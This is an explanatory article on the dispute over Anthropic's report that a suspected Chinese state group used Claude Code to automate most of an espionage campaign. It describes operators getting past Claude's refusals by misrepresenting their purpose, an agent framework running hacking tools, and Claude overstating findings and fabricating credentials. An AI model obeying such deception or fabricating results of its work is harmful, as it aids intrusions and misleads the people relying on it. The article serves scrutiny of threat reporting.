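# Security researchers' skepticism of Anthropic's GTG-1002 AI espionage report

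## What Anthropic reported in November 2025

GTG-1002 is the name that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models, gave to a group of hackers it accused of spying for the Chinese state. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, which Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) explains is an internal label for actors the company has observed abusing AI. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that the group had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Anthropic called the case the first of its kind. Many security researchers disbelieved all or part of its account, and the argument that followed concerned both the incident and how far outsiders should trust an AI company's own account of how people misuse its models.

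### What a threat-intelligence report is for

A threat-intelligence report is a published account of an attacker's activity, meant to help others detect and stop it. Attackers tend to use the same methods on many victims, so an organization that learns how they got into someone else's network can check its own for signs of the same methods. In *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, a manual from the US standards agency NIST, Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) write that sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase they borrow from the security specialist Tony Sager.

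Defenders rely mostly on two kinds of information about an attack. An indicator of compromise (IoC) is a trace of the attack that they can search for in their own systems, such as the IP address of a server the attackers used, a suspicious domain name, or the hash of a malicious file (a short string computed from the file's contents that identifies it). Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) describe how the attacker works. A tactic is a broad aim, such as getting hold of passwords; a technique is a way of pursuing that aim; a procedure is the exact way one group carries it out. Indicators are easy to search for but go out of date quickly, since an attacker can rent a new server in minutes. TTPs are harder to spot, but they change more slowly.

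Analysts describe TTPs using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker techniques that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. *Turning Intelligence into Action with MITRE ATT&CK* (Nickels and Pennington, 2019) describes it as "a common language" based on real-world observations. When a report maps an intrusion to ATT&CK, defenders can check whether their existing tools would catch each technique.

Sources differ on how much of this a report must contain. Johnson and colleagues define threat intelligence reports as "generally prose documents" about TTPs, actors and targets, and they list indicators as a separate type of information. A report without IoCs would still fit that definition. Practitioners usually want more. An offensive-security specialist who writes as djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, listed the typical contents to show what Anthropic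 had left out: domain names and file hashes tied to the campaign, an ATT&CK mapping, originating IP addresses, the attackers' tools, and recommendations for defenders.

### Agents, Claude Code and MCP

A chatbot answers a question with text. An agent is an AI model that repeatedly takes an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action, with little human input. "Without tools, Claude can only respond with text", Anthropic writes in its guide *How Claude Code works*. Claude Code is the software layer that gives Claude tools to read and edit files, run commands and search the web. Programmers mostly use it to write and test code, but it can run any command that its user could type into a terminal, including those that run security software.

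The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic created it because every new data source had needed its own custom connection, according to the company's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. With MCP, a developer builds a small server around a tool once, and any compatible AI application can then use the tool.

Developers often place an agent inside a larger program that schedules its tasks, stores its memory and manages its tools, as Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* explains. According to Anthropic, the GTG-1002 operators built such a program, an orchestration framework that handed tasks to Claude, connected it to tools through MCP and tracked progress. The tools were overwhelmingly ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing, in which organizations authorize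 break-in attempts to find their own weaknesses. The group focused its development work on integrating these tools and developed little new malware.

### The campaign as Anthropic described it

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it. Two months later it published its findings in a 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a shorter blog post with the same title (2025). Their wording differs in places, sometimes in ways that matter.

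The group went after roughly 30 targets in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government across several countries. Anthropic named none of them and confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), which drew on an interview with Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, put the number at no more than four. According to the same story, Anthropic said the hackers had not broken into any part of the US government but would not say whether they had tried.

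During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. Afterwards it improved the classifiers that scan Claude's traffic for signs of hacking and began work on a system for detecting autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic also acknowledged that it can see only how people use Claude. A security firm called in by a victim would normally start with the logs of the network that the hackers entered.

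Claude's training is supposed to make it refuse harmful requests, and the operators got around this by misrepresenting their purpose to the model. Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases:

1. Target selection: human operators chose the targets and started the framework, and Claude did very little.
2. Reconnaissance: Claude surveyed the systems of several targets in parallel and flagged possible weak points, with minimal human involvement.
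3. Vulnerability discovery: Claude looked for flaws, tested them and wrote up the results, and a human had to approve the move to active exploitation.
4. Credentials and lateral movement (spreading from one system to others on the same network): Claude collected logins and worked out what each one opened, while humans reviewed them and authorized access to particularly sensitive systems.
5. Data collection: Claude extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value, and humans approved the final selection to steal.
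6. Documentation: Claude kept records of the operation throughout, without any human approval step, and Anthropic saw evidence that the operators later handed their access to other teams.

The report gives two examples of how the work was divided between Claude and the human operator. In the first, finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the second, stealing data from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. In both, the operator reviewed Claude's findings and approved the next step. Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at these times.

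### The headline claims and the stated limitation

Most newspapers repeated the figure of 80–90%. In the full report, this is the share of "all tactical work" that the AI executed independently, and Anthropic estimated the human contribution at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the blog post, Anthropic wrote more loosely that the AI performed "80-90% of the campaign" and that humans stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign. Tactical work, total effort and the campaign may not be the same quantity, since choosing targets and building the framework are part of the campaign but hardly count as tactical work. Anthropic based the estimate on the operation's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity.

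Anthropic claimed two firsts in the report. It wrote that it believed this to be the "first documented case of a cyberattack largely executed without human intervention at scale". It also stated, without the qualifier "we believe", that this was the first documented case of agentic AI getting into "confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection", including major technology corporations and government agencies. Both claims are limited to documented cases, so there may have been earlier attacks that nobody published, and "largely" in the first claim means that people were still involved.

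Analysts usually attach a confidence level to an attribution, their judgement of who was behind an attack. In the blog post, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. In the full report, it stated the same conclusion as fact, with no confidence level. Neither text gives the grounds for the attribution.

Anthropic also reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the operation, for example by claiming to have logins that did not work or by presenting public information as a major discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. Anthropic put this more mildly in its blog post, writing that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and "occasionally" made up credentials. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude would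 exaggerate the access it had gained, which made human review necessary. This matters for the 80–90% figure because some of the work that Claude did alone was wrong.

Anthropic concluded that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had "dropped substantially" and that less experienced groups might now be able to mount operations on this scale. It urged security teams to experiment with AI for defence and said its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case.

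### The correction of the request rate

The blog post originally gave the speed of the attack as "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November, the day after publication, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and added a note calling the old wording an error.

The original wording gave a rate of thousands per second. The corrected wording gives a total in the thousands, at a rate of perhaps a few per second, so the original overstated the speed by a factor of something like a thousand. The correction came quickly. *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’* (Smith, 2025), a Fortune article time-stamped 9:53 a.m. Eastern on 14 November, already quotes the new wording. But other outlets had already copied the old figure, and it still appears in a news item carried by LexisNexis (2025).

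The full report gives the rate as "multiple operations per second", in line with the corrected post, although its summary still refers to "physically impossible request rates". A person could not keep typing even a few requests per second. The error was still awkward because Anthropic had offered the operation's speed as proof that the AI was working autonomously, but had badly misstated that speed in its public post.

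### The first reaction, 13 to 17 November

Within days, critics objected that Anthropic had given no evidence outsiders could check, that it had overstated how much the AI did alone and how new this was, and that the report served the company's commercial and political interests. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quoted the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "marketing guff", and noted that others thought it was "made up". Other responses during the same period expressed alarm rather than doubt.

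- 13 November: Anthropic published the report and the post. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers had attacked "literally with the click of a button", followed by minimal human interaction. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the US of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China.
- 14 November: Anthropic corrected the request rate. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, professed not to know the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender complained of "bold, speculative claims" in BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*. On LinkedIn the British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report held nothing defenders could act on. Jen Easterly, a former head of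 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks the AI had really accelerated. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quoted both posts.
- 16 November: Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) described the campaign as "fully automated", which is more than Anthropic had claimed, and quoted Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, who warned that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority. On the same day djnn published a post arguing that the report "smells like bullshit".
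- 17 November: Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Warns of AI-Driven Hacking Campaign Linked to China* (2025) reported that some people had welcomed a wake-up call while others saw a "marketing ploy". It also carried a reply to Murphy from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and an advocate of open-source models: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

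## The missing technical evidence and the attribution to China

Some critics who said that Anthropic had given no evidence wanted traces of the attack that defenders could search for in their own networks. Others wanted a record of Claude's actions, so they could judge how much of the work the AI had done. Anthropic published neither in November 2025. It also published no grounds for blaming China, although Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, gave some in an interview.

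### Indicators of compromise

Kevin Beaumont complained on LinkedIn that the report had no indicators of compromise (IoCs) and that its techniques were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". An information security consultant who posts as Kostas T called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack. The blogger djnn asked which tools the attackers had used, what they had stolen, who was at risk and how an emergency response team could recognize an AI agent in its network. Anthropic had described the tools only by type, such as network scanners and password crackers. The security blog mbgsec (2025) also criticized the lack of code snippets and network captures (recordings of traffic), and objected that Anthropic had nonetheless given capable hackers a blueprint to copy. Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's request for technical information.

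Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without indicators, defenders could not tell whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too. This mattered because Anthropic could see only the Claude side of the operation and may not have known of every victim. Murray contrasted the report with a recent advisory in which the US agency CISA and its foreign partners published detailed indicators for an ongoing Chinese state espionage campaign.

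Indicators can also serve as evidence, even when out of date. A company that found an attacker's server address in its September 2025 logs, alongside signs of a break-in, would have its own reason to believe Anthropic's account.

### Prompts, code and failures

In a LinkedIn post, former CISA director Jen Easterly credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unknown which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, how the chains of agents worked, where the model hallucinated, how often humans had to step in and how reliable the results were. She asked for "prompts, code samples, failures, friction points", CyberScoop reported.

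An outsider could use that material to test the claims about autonomy. The prompts would show how often an operator corrected Claude or told it what to do next. Code samples would show whether Claude's code did anything that existing tools could not, and a list of failures would give an error rate. IoCs could not answer these questions, because a victim's logs may show which server a scan came from but not whether a person, a simple script or an AI model started it.

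*Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's threat-research arm, Talos, shows some of what researchers can learn from such records. Talos analysed material that attackers left behind after using AI. It found that novices could build malicious tools but had limited success with them, while skilled users got far more from the same kind of help. Nobody outside Anthropic can make that comparison for GTG-1002.

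Anthropic had a plausible reason to withhold the prompts, since other attackers might reuse them. That reason does not apply to everything on Easterly's list. Publishing a count of human interventions, or the share of Claude's reported logins that failed, would not help attackers.

### The replies about private sharing and common tools

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared IoCs with technology firms, research labs and other organizations with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to give them to the general public. Klein and two colleagues later wrote in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) that the company continues to share technical indicators with partners in government and industry.

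This answers much of the complaint about detection. A large security company that receives an attacker's address can build it into products that protect thousands of customers, without those customers needing to see it. But an organization outside these arrangements depends on somebody else to pass the information on. In the quoted remarks, Klein also doesn't explain why the information should be withheld from the public. The usual worry is that publication would warn the attackers, but this seems weak here because Anthropic had banned their accounts two months earlier and had just announced the discovery publicly.

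Others doubted that IoCs would have added much. A reader who signs as KC, commenting under Schneier (2025), *AI as Cyberattacker*, pointed out that the attackers had relied on open-source penetration-testing tools. KC asked whether defenders needed the indicators or more an understanding of the operation's speed, scale and sophistication. The point is fair for file hashes, because a popular network scanner has the same hash whether a spy or a paid tester runs it, and many security products already recognize such tools. Other indicators could still have helped other victims, such as the addresses of the servers the attackers ran the tools from, or the name of the backdoor account that Anthropic said they created on one victim's system.

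Neither reply answers the criticism that nobody can check the report. Companies that received the indicators privately may have compared them with their own records, but none appears to have announced a result. Whether existing products would have caught the tools is irrelevant to whether Anthropic described the attack accurately.

Beaumont drew the opposite lesson from the attackers' use of common tools. In a Mastodon post agreeing with Jeremy Kirk, another critic of the report, Beaumont wrote that the operational impact "should likely be zero", because existing detections would most likely work. The post also suggested that Anthropic had left out the IoCs because it did not "want to be called out over that". The practical advice may well be right. The accusation is weaker, because Anthropic had already disclosed what Beaumont thought it was hiding. It had written that the attackers relied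 "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools and had concentrated on integrating them. Anthropic claimed that the way the attackers had used an AI to run these tools was new, and a list of hashes would not have tested that claim.

### A comparison: Volexity's report on UTA0388

On 8 October 2025, a month before Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Volexity accused a China-linked group it calls UTA0388 of using AI, and published the traces. Over three months, Volexity had watched the group run dozens of spear-phishing campaigns, which use emails tailored to their recipients. The group wrote under fictional identities in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German, and most of its first emails linked to pages that led to malware, according to the summary in OffSeq's *APT Meets GPT* (2025).

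Volexity had no access to any AI company's logs, so it based its argument on what the attackers sent. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* lists some of the oddities Volexity found. The senders claimed to work for institutions that did not exist, and some emails mixed English, Mandarin and German. The archives that carried the malware also held pornographic videos, nonsensical text and Buddhist chants. Volexity conceded that no single item could prove the group used a language model, but argued that the senseless decisions, the pace and the variety of the campaigns together justified "a high degree of confidence" that it did.

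Volexity published IoCs and TTPs along with its reasoning, so a sceptic who argued that careless people using translation software also make strange mistakes could examine the same evidence. In *Attacking Asia with AI*, the security firm CyCraft also read the errors as signs of AI-generated text that no human had checked.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Anthropic. Volexity had to infer that the attackers used AI at all, and it could hardly have estimated how much of the work the AI did. Anthropic had the logs, so it was in a better position than Volexity to prove its main claim, but it published less of the proof.

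### The entry in MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE has since added the incident to ATT&CK as campaign C0062, which gives defenders the mapping that djnn had said was missing. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* attributes the operation to a "likely China nexus" actor and lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. The listing provides little independent confirmation that the attack happened as described, because all 26 entries cite the same single reference and their wording closely follows Anthropic's report, including its list of tool types. A second reference supports only the summary at the top.

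MITRE appears to go beyond Anthropic's report in one place. It classifies the attackers' penetration-testing servers under "Compromise Infrastructure", the technique of taking over someone else's machines. Anthropic wrote only that the attackers ran commands on "dedicated penetration testing systems", which they may have rented.

Anthropic published its own mapping in June 2026, when Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned over a year. They counted 30 techniques for GTG-1002, across 13 of the 14 tactics in ATT&CK. They reported that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with penetration-testing tools. They also named three techniques missing from MITRE's entry, including remote access through SSH, a standard way of logging in to another computer. Anthropic evidently knew more about the operation than it had published in 2025.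 These details would still not help a company search its logs, because legitimate testers and administrators routinely use Kali Linux and SSH.

### The grounds for blaming China

Klein gave CyberScoop several reasons for the attribution and said he had others he could not disclose. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Its targets matched what Anthropic took to be the goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. The operators mostly worked from nine to six "like a standard bureaucrat", took weekends off and at one point seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

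The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, because it would be hard to explain away the group's use of a server that investigators had already tied to Chinese intelligence. But Klein named neither the servers nor the earlier groups. The missing IoCs weaken Anthropic's case most here, since other firms could have compared them with their own records of Chinese operations. The targeting is equally hard to assess while the targets remain anonymous, and many governments would like to spy on technology companies and foreign ministries. The working hours are better evidence of salaried staff than of a particular country, since other places share China's time zone and a careful group could imitate a Chinese schedule. CyberScoop itself called these details circumstantial.

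Investigators often link a new attack to an old one through custom malware, but GTG-1002 developed so little of its own that they could hardly do so here. AI may also weaken this method more generally. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its malware arsenal, and predicts that grouping attacks by the attackers' behaviour is "about to get a lot harder".

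Anthropic gave readers more to check in a later case. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Russian espionage operation and notes that the attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that other companies also track. The report also gives one operator's online handle and names the malware. Anthropic does not appear to have publicly linked GTG-1002 to any group that others know by name.

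### Why a Chinese state group would use Claude

The Grugq, a pseudonymous security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers had to use Anthropic if China was doing so well in the AI race. mbgsec similarly argued that state hackers want to keep a good system secret and have plenty of Chinese models to choose from. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a large American AI company was far more likely to notice the hackers than the operators of an open-source model would be. Saade concluded that the hackers "did want to be seen" and might have been sending Washington a message about what they could do.

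That last theory is hard to reconcile with later testimony to Congress by Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous uses of the company's models. He said GTG-1002 had invested significant resources in avoiding detection, which people who want an audience do not usually do. Here too, Anthropic is the only source.

Other cases also make it less puzzling that Chinese hackers would use an American model. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese actor using Claude across nearly all ATT&CK tactics, against targets that included telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam, as The Star reported. OpenAI had said in February that a Chinese security operation had built an AI-powered surveillance tool. Google found state-backed hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea using AI in late 2025, although it had "not yet observed" any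 of them gaining abilities that fundamentally changed the threat. If these companies are right, Chinese operators do use American models when convenient. The objection shows that the choice was risky for the hackers, but it doesn't show that they weren't Chinese.

### China's denial and Anthropic's changing wording

Beijing's response adds very little, since China would presumably have answered the same way whether or not the accusation was true. On 14 November 2025, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian objected to "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity" and said China had stated its position many times. The transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), contains no rebuttal of any particular claim.

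Anthropic has not described the group consistently. In November 2025 it said the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, "with high confidence" in its blog post and without any qualifier in the full report. A month later Graham told Congress that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the group. By September 2026 Anthropic was referring to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", in a passage that does not mention China.

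"Suspected" is weaker than "high confidence", but the change may not be a retreat. Anthropic also applies the phrase "suspected state-sponsored groups" to other hackers in the same report, so the wording could be house style. The passage does not explain the change. Someone who had read only the full 2025 report would still think the attribution more certain than Anthropic's later wording implies.

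### The search for independent confirmation

As of early December 2026, no victim, government or outside security firm appears to have publicly confirmed the intrusions or the Chinese attribution from its own evidence. Several official documents discuss the case, but they rely on Anthropic's account.

*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) records a congressional hearing on 17 December 2025. Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, described the attack as having "successfully taken place", and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the full committee, cited Anthropic's report. Anthropic's Logan Graham testified under oath, which made lying riskier but did not give the members a second source. Two US senators, Hassan and Ernst, were more careful in a letter urging the National Cyber Director to work with Congress on the threat.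 They introduced the central claim with "According to Anthropic".

The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against Anthropic's report. Companies and governments often keep quiet when spies get into their networks, and the agencies that Anthropic notified may have classified what they know. A victim's account would be most useful for the handful of break-ins that Anthropic counted as successful, because Claude sometimes claimed access it did not have and Anthropic did not explain how it "validated" those break-ins.

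## How autonomous and how new the attack was

The 80–90% figure depends on what counts as work. In Anthropic's two timed examples, the human share was about 1–14%, but counting the work of building the attackers' software would raise it. Critics also doubted that the attack was new, since hackers have automated their tools for decades. AI models became much better at hacking in 2026, which makes it more plausible that an AI could run most of an attack but doesn't establish that Claude did so in September 2025.

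### What the 80–90% figure measures

Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind the figure. Readers can roughly check it using the times in Anthropic's two examples, by dividing the operator's time by the total to get the human share.

| Example | Claude | Operator | Operator's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14% |
| Stealing data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14% |

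The low end comes from pairing Claude's longest run with the operator's shortest review, and the high end comes from the reverse. If longer runs needed longer reviews, the operator's share was about 3–5%. Claude would then have done about 95% of the work by time, which is more than Anthropic claimed. Anthropic's figure must therefore be based on something other than these times, or include human work outside these examples, such as choosing targets.

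Anthropic could not see all of the human work. An afternoon spent testing logins by hand or repairing a server would leave no trace in Claude's records. Anthropic wrote that Claude's errors required "careful validation of all claimed results", which would be hard to do in two to ten minutes. The true human share is probably higher than the table suggests, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people, which gives another way to measure the attack's autonomy. If one operator did the work of ten people, the human share of the labour was 10 percent, and with two operators it was 20 percent. This matches Anthropic's estimate that humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", but Anthropic has not said that it calculated the figure this way, or how many operators there were.

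Counting only the critical decisions gives a very different answer. Anthropic's blog post mentioned four to six "critical decision points" in each hacking campaign, and humans made the decision at every one. But Claude made far more small choices, such as which stolen login to try on which system, so if every choice counts equally, the human share is almost zero.

### The human work that Klein described

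In his CyberScoop interview, Klein described a smaller role for the AI than Anthropic's headline claims did. "The hardest part of this entire system was building this framework", he said, and people built it. The "click of a button" he had described to The Wall Street Journal was possible only because they had built that software first. CyberScoop added that connecting Claude to the hacking tools also took coding skill and planning.

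Anthropic did not say how long the framework took to build, but that time could change the human share of the work, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that two developers spent four weeks building it, or 320 hours in total, and that Claude then worked for ten hours on each of 30 targets while the operators spent half an hour on each. Humans would have worked 335 hours and Claude 300, a human share of 53%. If the group eventually used the framework against 300 targets in total, the human share would fall to about 14%.

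A company worried about the group's next campaign can ignore the work of building the framework, because the attackers only have to do it once. But anyone asking whether unskilled hackers could run a similar attack should include that work, since those hackers would first need to build or obtain a framework.

Klein also told CyberScoop about a human check that is missing from Anthropic's first example. He said Claude first sent back a list of the systems it had found, and did not start penetration testing "until the human reviews". In Anthropic's example, the operator steps in only after Claude has found a flaw, written an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and confirmed that it works. The procedure may have varied between targets, or Anthropic may have simplified the example. Either way, the published times may leave out some of the reviews.

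The attack still needed a human operator, and "that's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic", Klein said. He still considered it the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen. In March 2025, he said, hackers were copying and pasting text from chatbots to build malware and phishing emails. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts faster, and by September one group was using it to run the attack.

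### Speed as evidence of autonomy

Anthropic wrote that the operation's tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". Several requests per second must have come from software rather than a person typing.

But the speed doesn't show that the software used any judgement. An ordinary network scanner can check thousands of addresses quickly by repeating the same steps for each. Several copies of Claude working in parallel would also produce a high request rate, even if each one were slow and often wrong.

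Anthropic's second argument was that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out. Anthropic thought this showed that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. This is weak evidence too, because a person who pastes in a long document and asks for a two-line summary produces the same pattern.

It is also unclear how much of the planning Claude did. In one passage of the full report, Anthropic described Claude as the "orchestration system" that split the attack into tasks. In another, it said Claude carried out specific technical actions while the framework's "orchestration logic" tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. If the second description is more accurate, ordinary code written by people did some of the work that readers might credit to the AI.

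In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation "a hybrid model" that was closer to "advanced automation than true autonomy".

The best evidence that Claude used judgement would be a record of it meeting something unexpected and changing its approach. Anthropic presumably has such records but published none. The database example in its report comes closest, because Claude reportedly read the stolen data and sorted it by intelligence value, which a scanner cannot do. But Anthropic published no sample of the results, so readers cannot tell whether Claude sorted the data well.

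### The case that little was new

Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could make AI models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". According to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted "90% of the time" when everyone else got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips".

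This misreads the figure. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, not that it succeeded 80–90% of the time, and it reported that Claude made things up for the attackers too. Others had also got good results from AI by then. CyberScoop pointed to XBOW, a startup whose AI tool had topped the leaderboards at companies that pay people to find security flaws, and to New York University researchers who had used ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Tentler also asked to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. That request was reasonable, and Anthropic has not published any logs.

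Ars Technica reported that many researchers compared AI to older hacking tools such as Metasploit and SEToolkit. Metasploit is a collection of ready-made exploits that a user can launch with a few commands, and SEToolkit helps users set up phishing attacks. Both are useful, but Ars Technica judged that neither made hackers much more capable or their attacks much more severe.

The comparison to Metasploit fits the tools Claude ran better than Claude itself. A person using Metasploit usually chooses the exploit, reads the result and decides what to try next, and Anthropic claimed that Claude did most of this. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial and not scary" but that it was scary to see an AI largely directing them. Mitrokotsa thought existing frameworks and scripts could have been similarly efficient.

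They disagree about whether a fixed script could have done Claude's job. A script can handle only the situations its author planned for, and every company's network is different, so a script would probably have got stuck more often than Claude. But Anthropic's examples do not show Claude dealing with anything unusual, so Mitrokotsa could be right that a script could have done much of the campaign.

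Ars Technica also asked what good the automation was when so few attacks succeeded. The Wall Street Journal reported at most four successes, about 13% of the roughly 30 targets. Nobody knows whether human hackers would have done better against the same organizations. If Klein's estimate is right and there was only one operator, a ten-person team would have needed 40 successful intrusions to match four per person, which is more than the number of targets. A spy agency may also consider one good source of secrets worth many failures.

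The low success rate arguably makes Anthropic's account more believable, because a company inventing a frightening story would presumably have described a more successful attack. Seun Ajao, who lectures in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought the story was probably overstated but listed the small number of successes among the details that "ring true".

Kevin Beaumont told Ars Technica that the attackers "aren't inventing something new". Anthropic had claimed only that the way the AI ran the tools was new. Even familiar tools can do more damage when they run faster, because defenders have less time to react. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, notes that security teams have automated the detection of known threats and some of the responses, but leave higher-level decisions to people. Detecting a well-known scanner is therefore little use if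 the data is stolen before an analyst reads the alert.

It isn't clear that GTG-1002 gained much from this. The attack paused whenever an operator reviewed Claude's work, and no victim has said it had too little time to respond.

### What AI could do by 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its live systems and carried out the attack from start to finish. According to *BlueSTAR*, the system consisted of models under evaluation, and the attack involved thousands of actions at machine speed. Hugging Face's disclosure is much better evidence of what AI can do than the GTG-1002 report because it came from the victim, but the attack happened ten months later, when models were far more capable.

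Controlled tests also show rapid progress. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which a model attacks simulated company networks without human help. A version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the tests do not show that it could break into a well-protected company.

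The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into a single index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model can write exploits for flaws.

Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on finding them had probably risen sharply too. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

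In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The exploit could bypass two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computer systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The group planned to use it on many victims, but its own mistakes probably interfered with the plan.

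The attackers in Google's case did have something new, which answers a version of Beaumont's objection. The case is weaker evidence of autonomy, because an AI can help write an exploit without running the attack. The same report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes a wider move towards "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers.

Ordinary cybercriminals seem to have gained much less. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examined 97,895 underground forum discussions from November 2022 to December 2025, including about 3,200 that the researchers read closely. Skilled users saved time by asking a chatbot about error messages instead of looking them up, while beginners found ready-made scripts more useful than chatbots. The researchers later added discussions up to July 2026. By then, forum users had widely adopted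 Claude, but mostly for general coding, and they used agents largely for dull administrative work.

Hughes and colleagues concluded that up to mid-2026 there was "no empirical evidence of major structural disruption" to the hacking side of cybercrime. Their finding counts against Anthropic's warning that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks like GTG-1002's. It provides little evidence about GTG-1002 itself, because state hackers are unlikely to discuss their work on open forums. Hughes and colleagues expected new techniques to come from organizations with large research budgets, including state security services.

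### Whether Claude could have done it in September 2025

AISI's tests give some idea of what AI models could do at the time. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released about two weeks after detecting the campaign, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. That sounds far short of Anthropic's examples, in which Claude worked for up to six hours.

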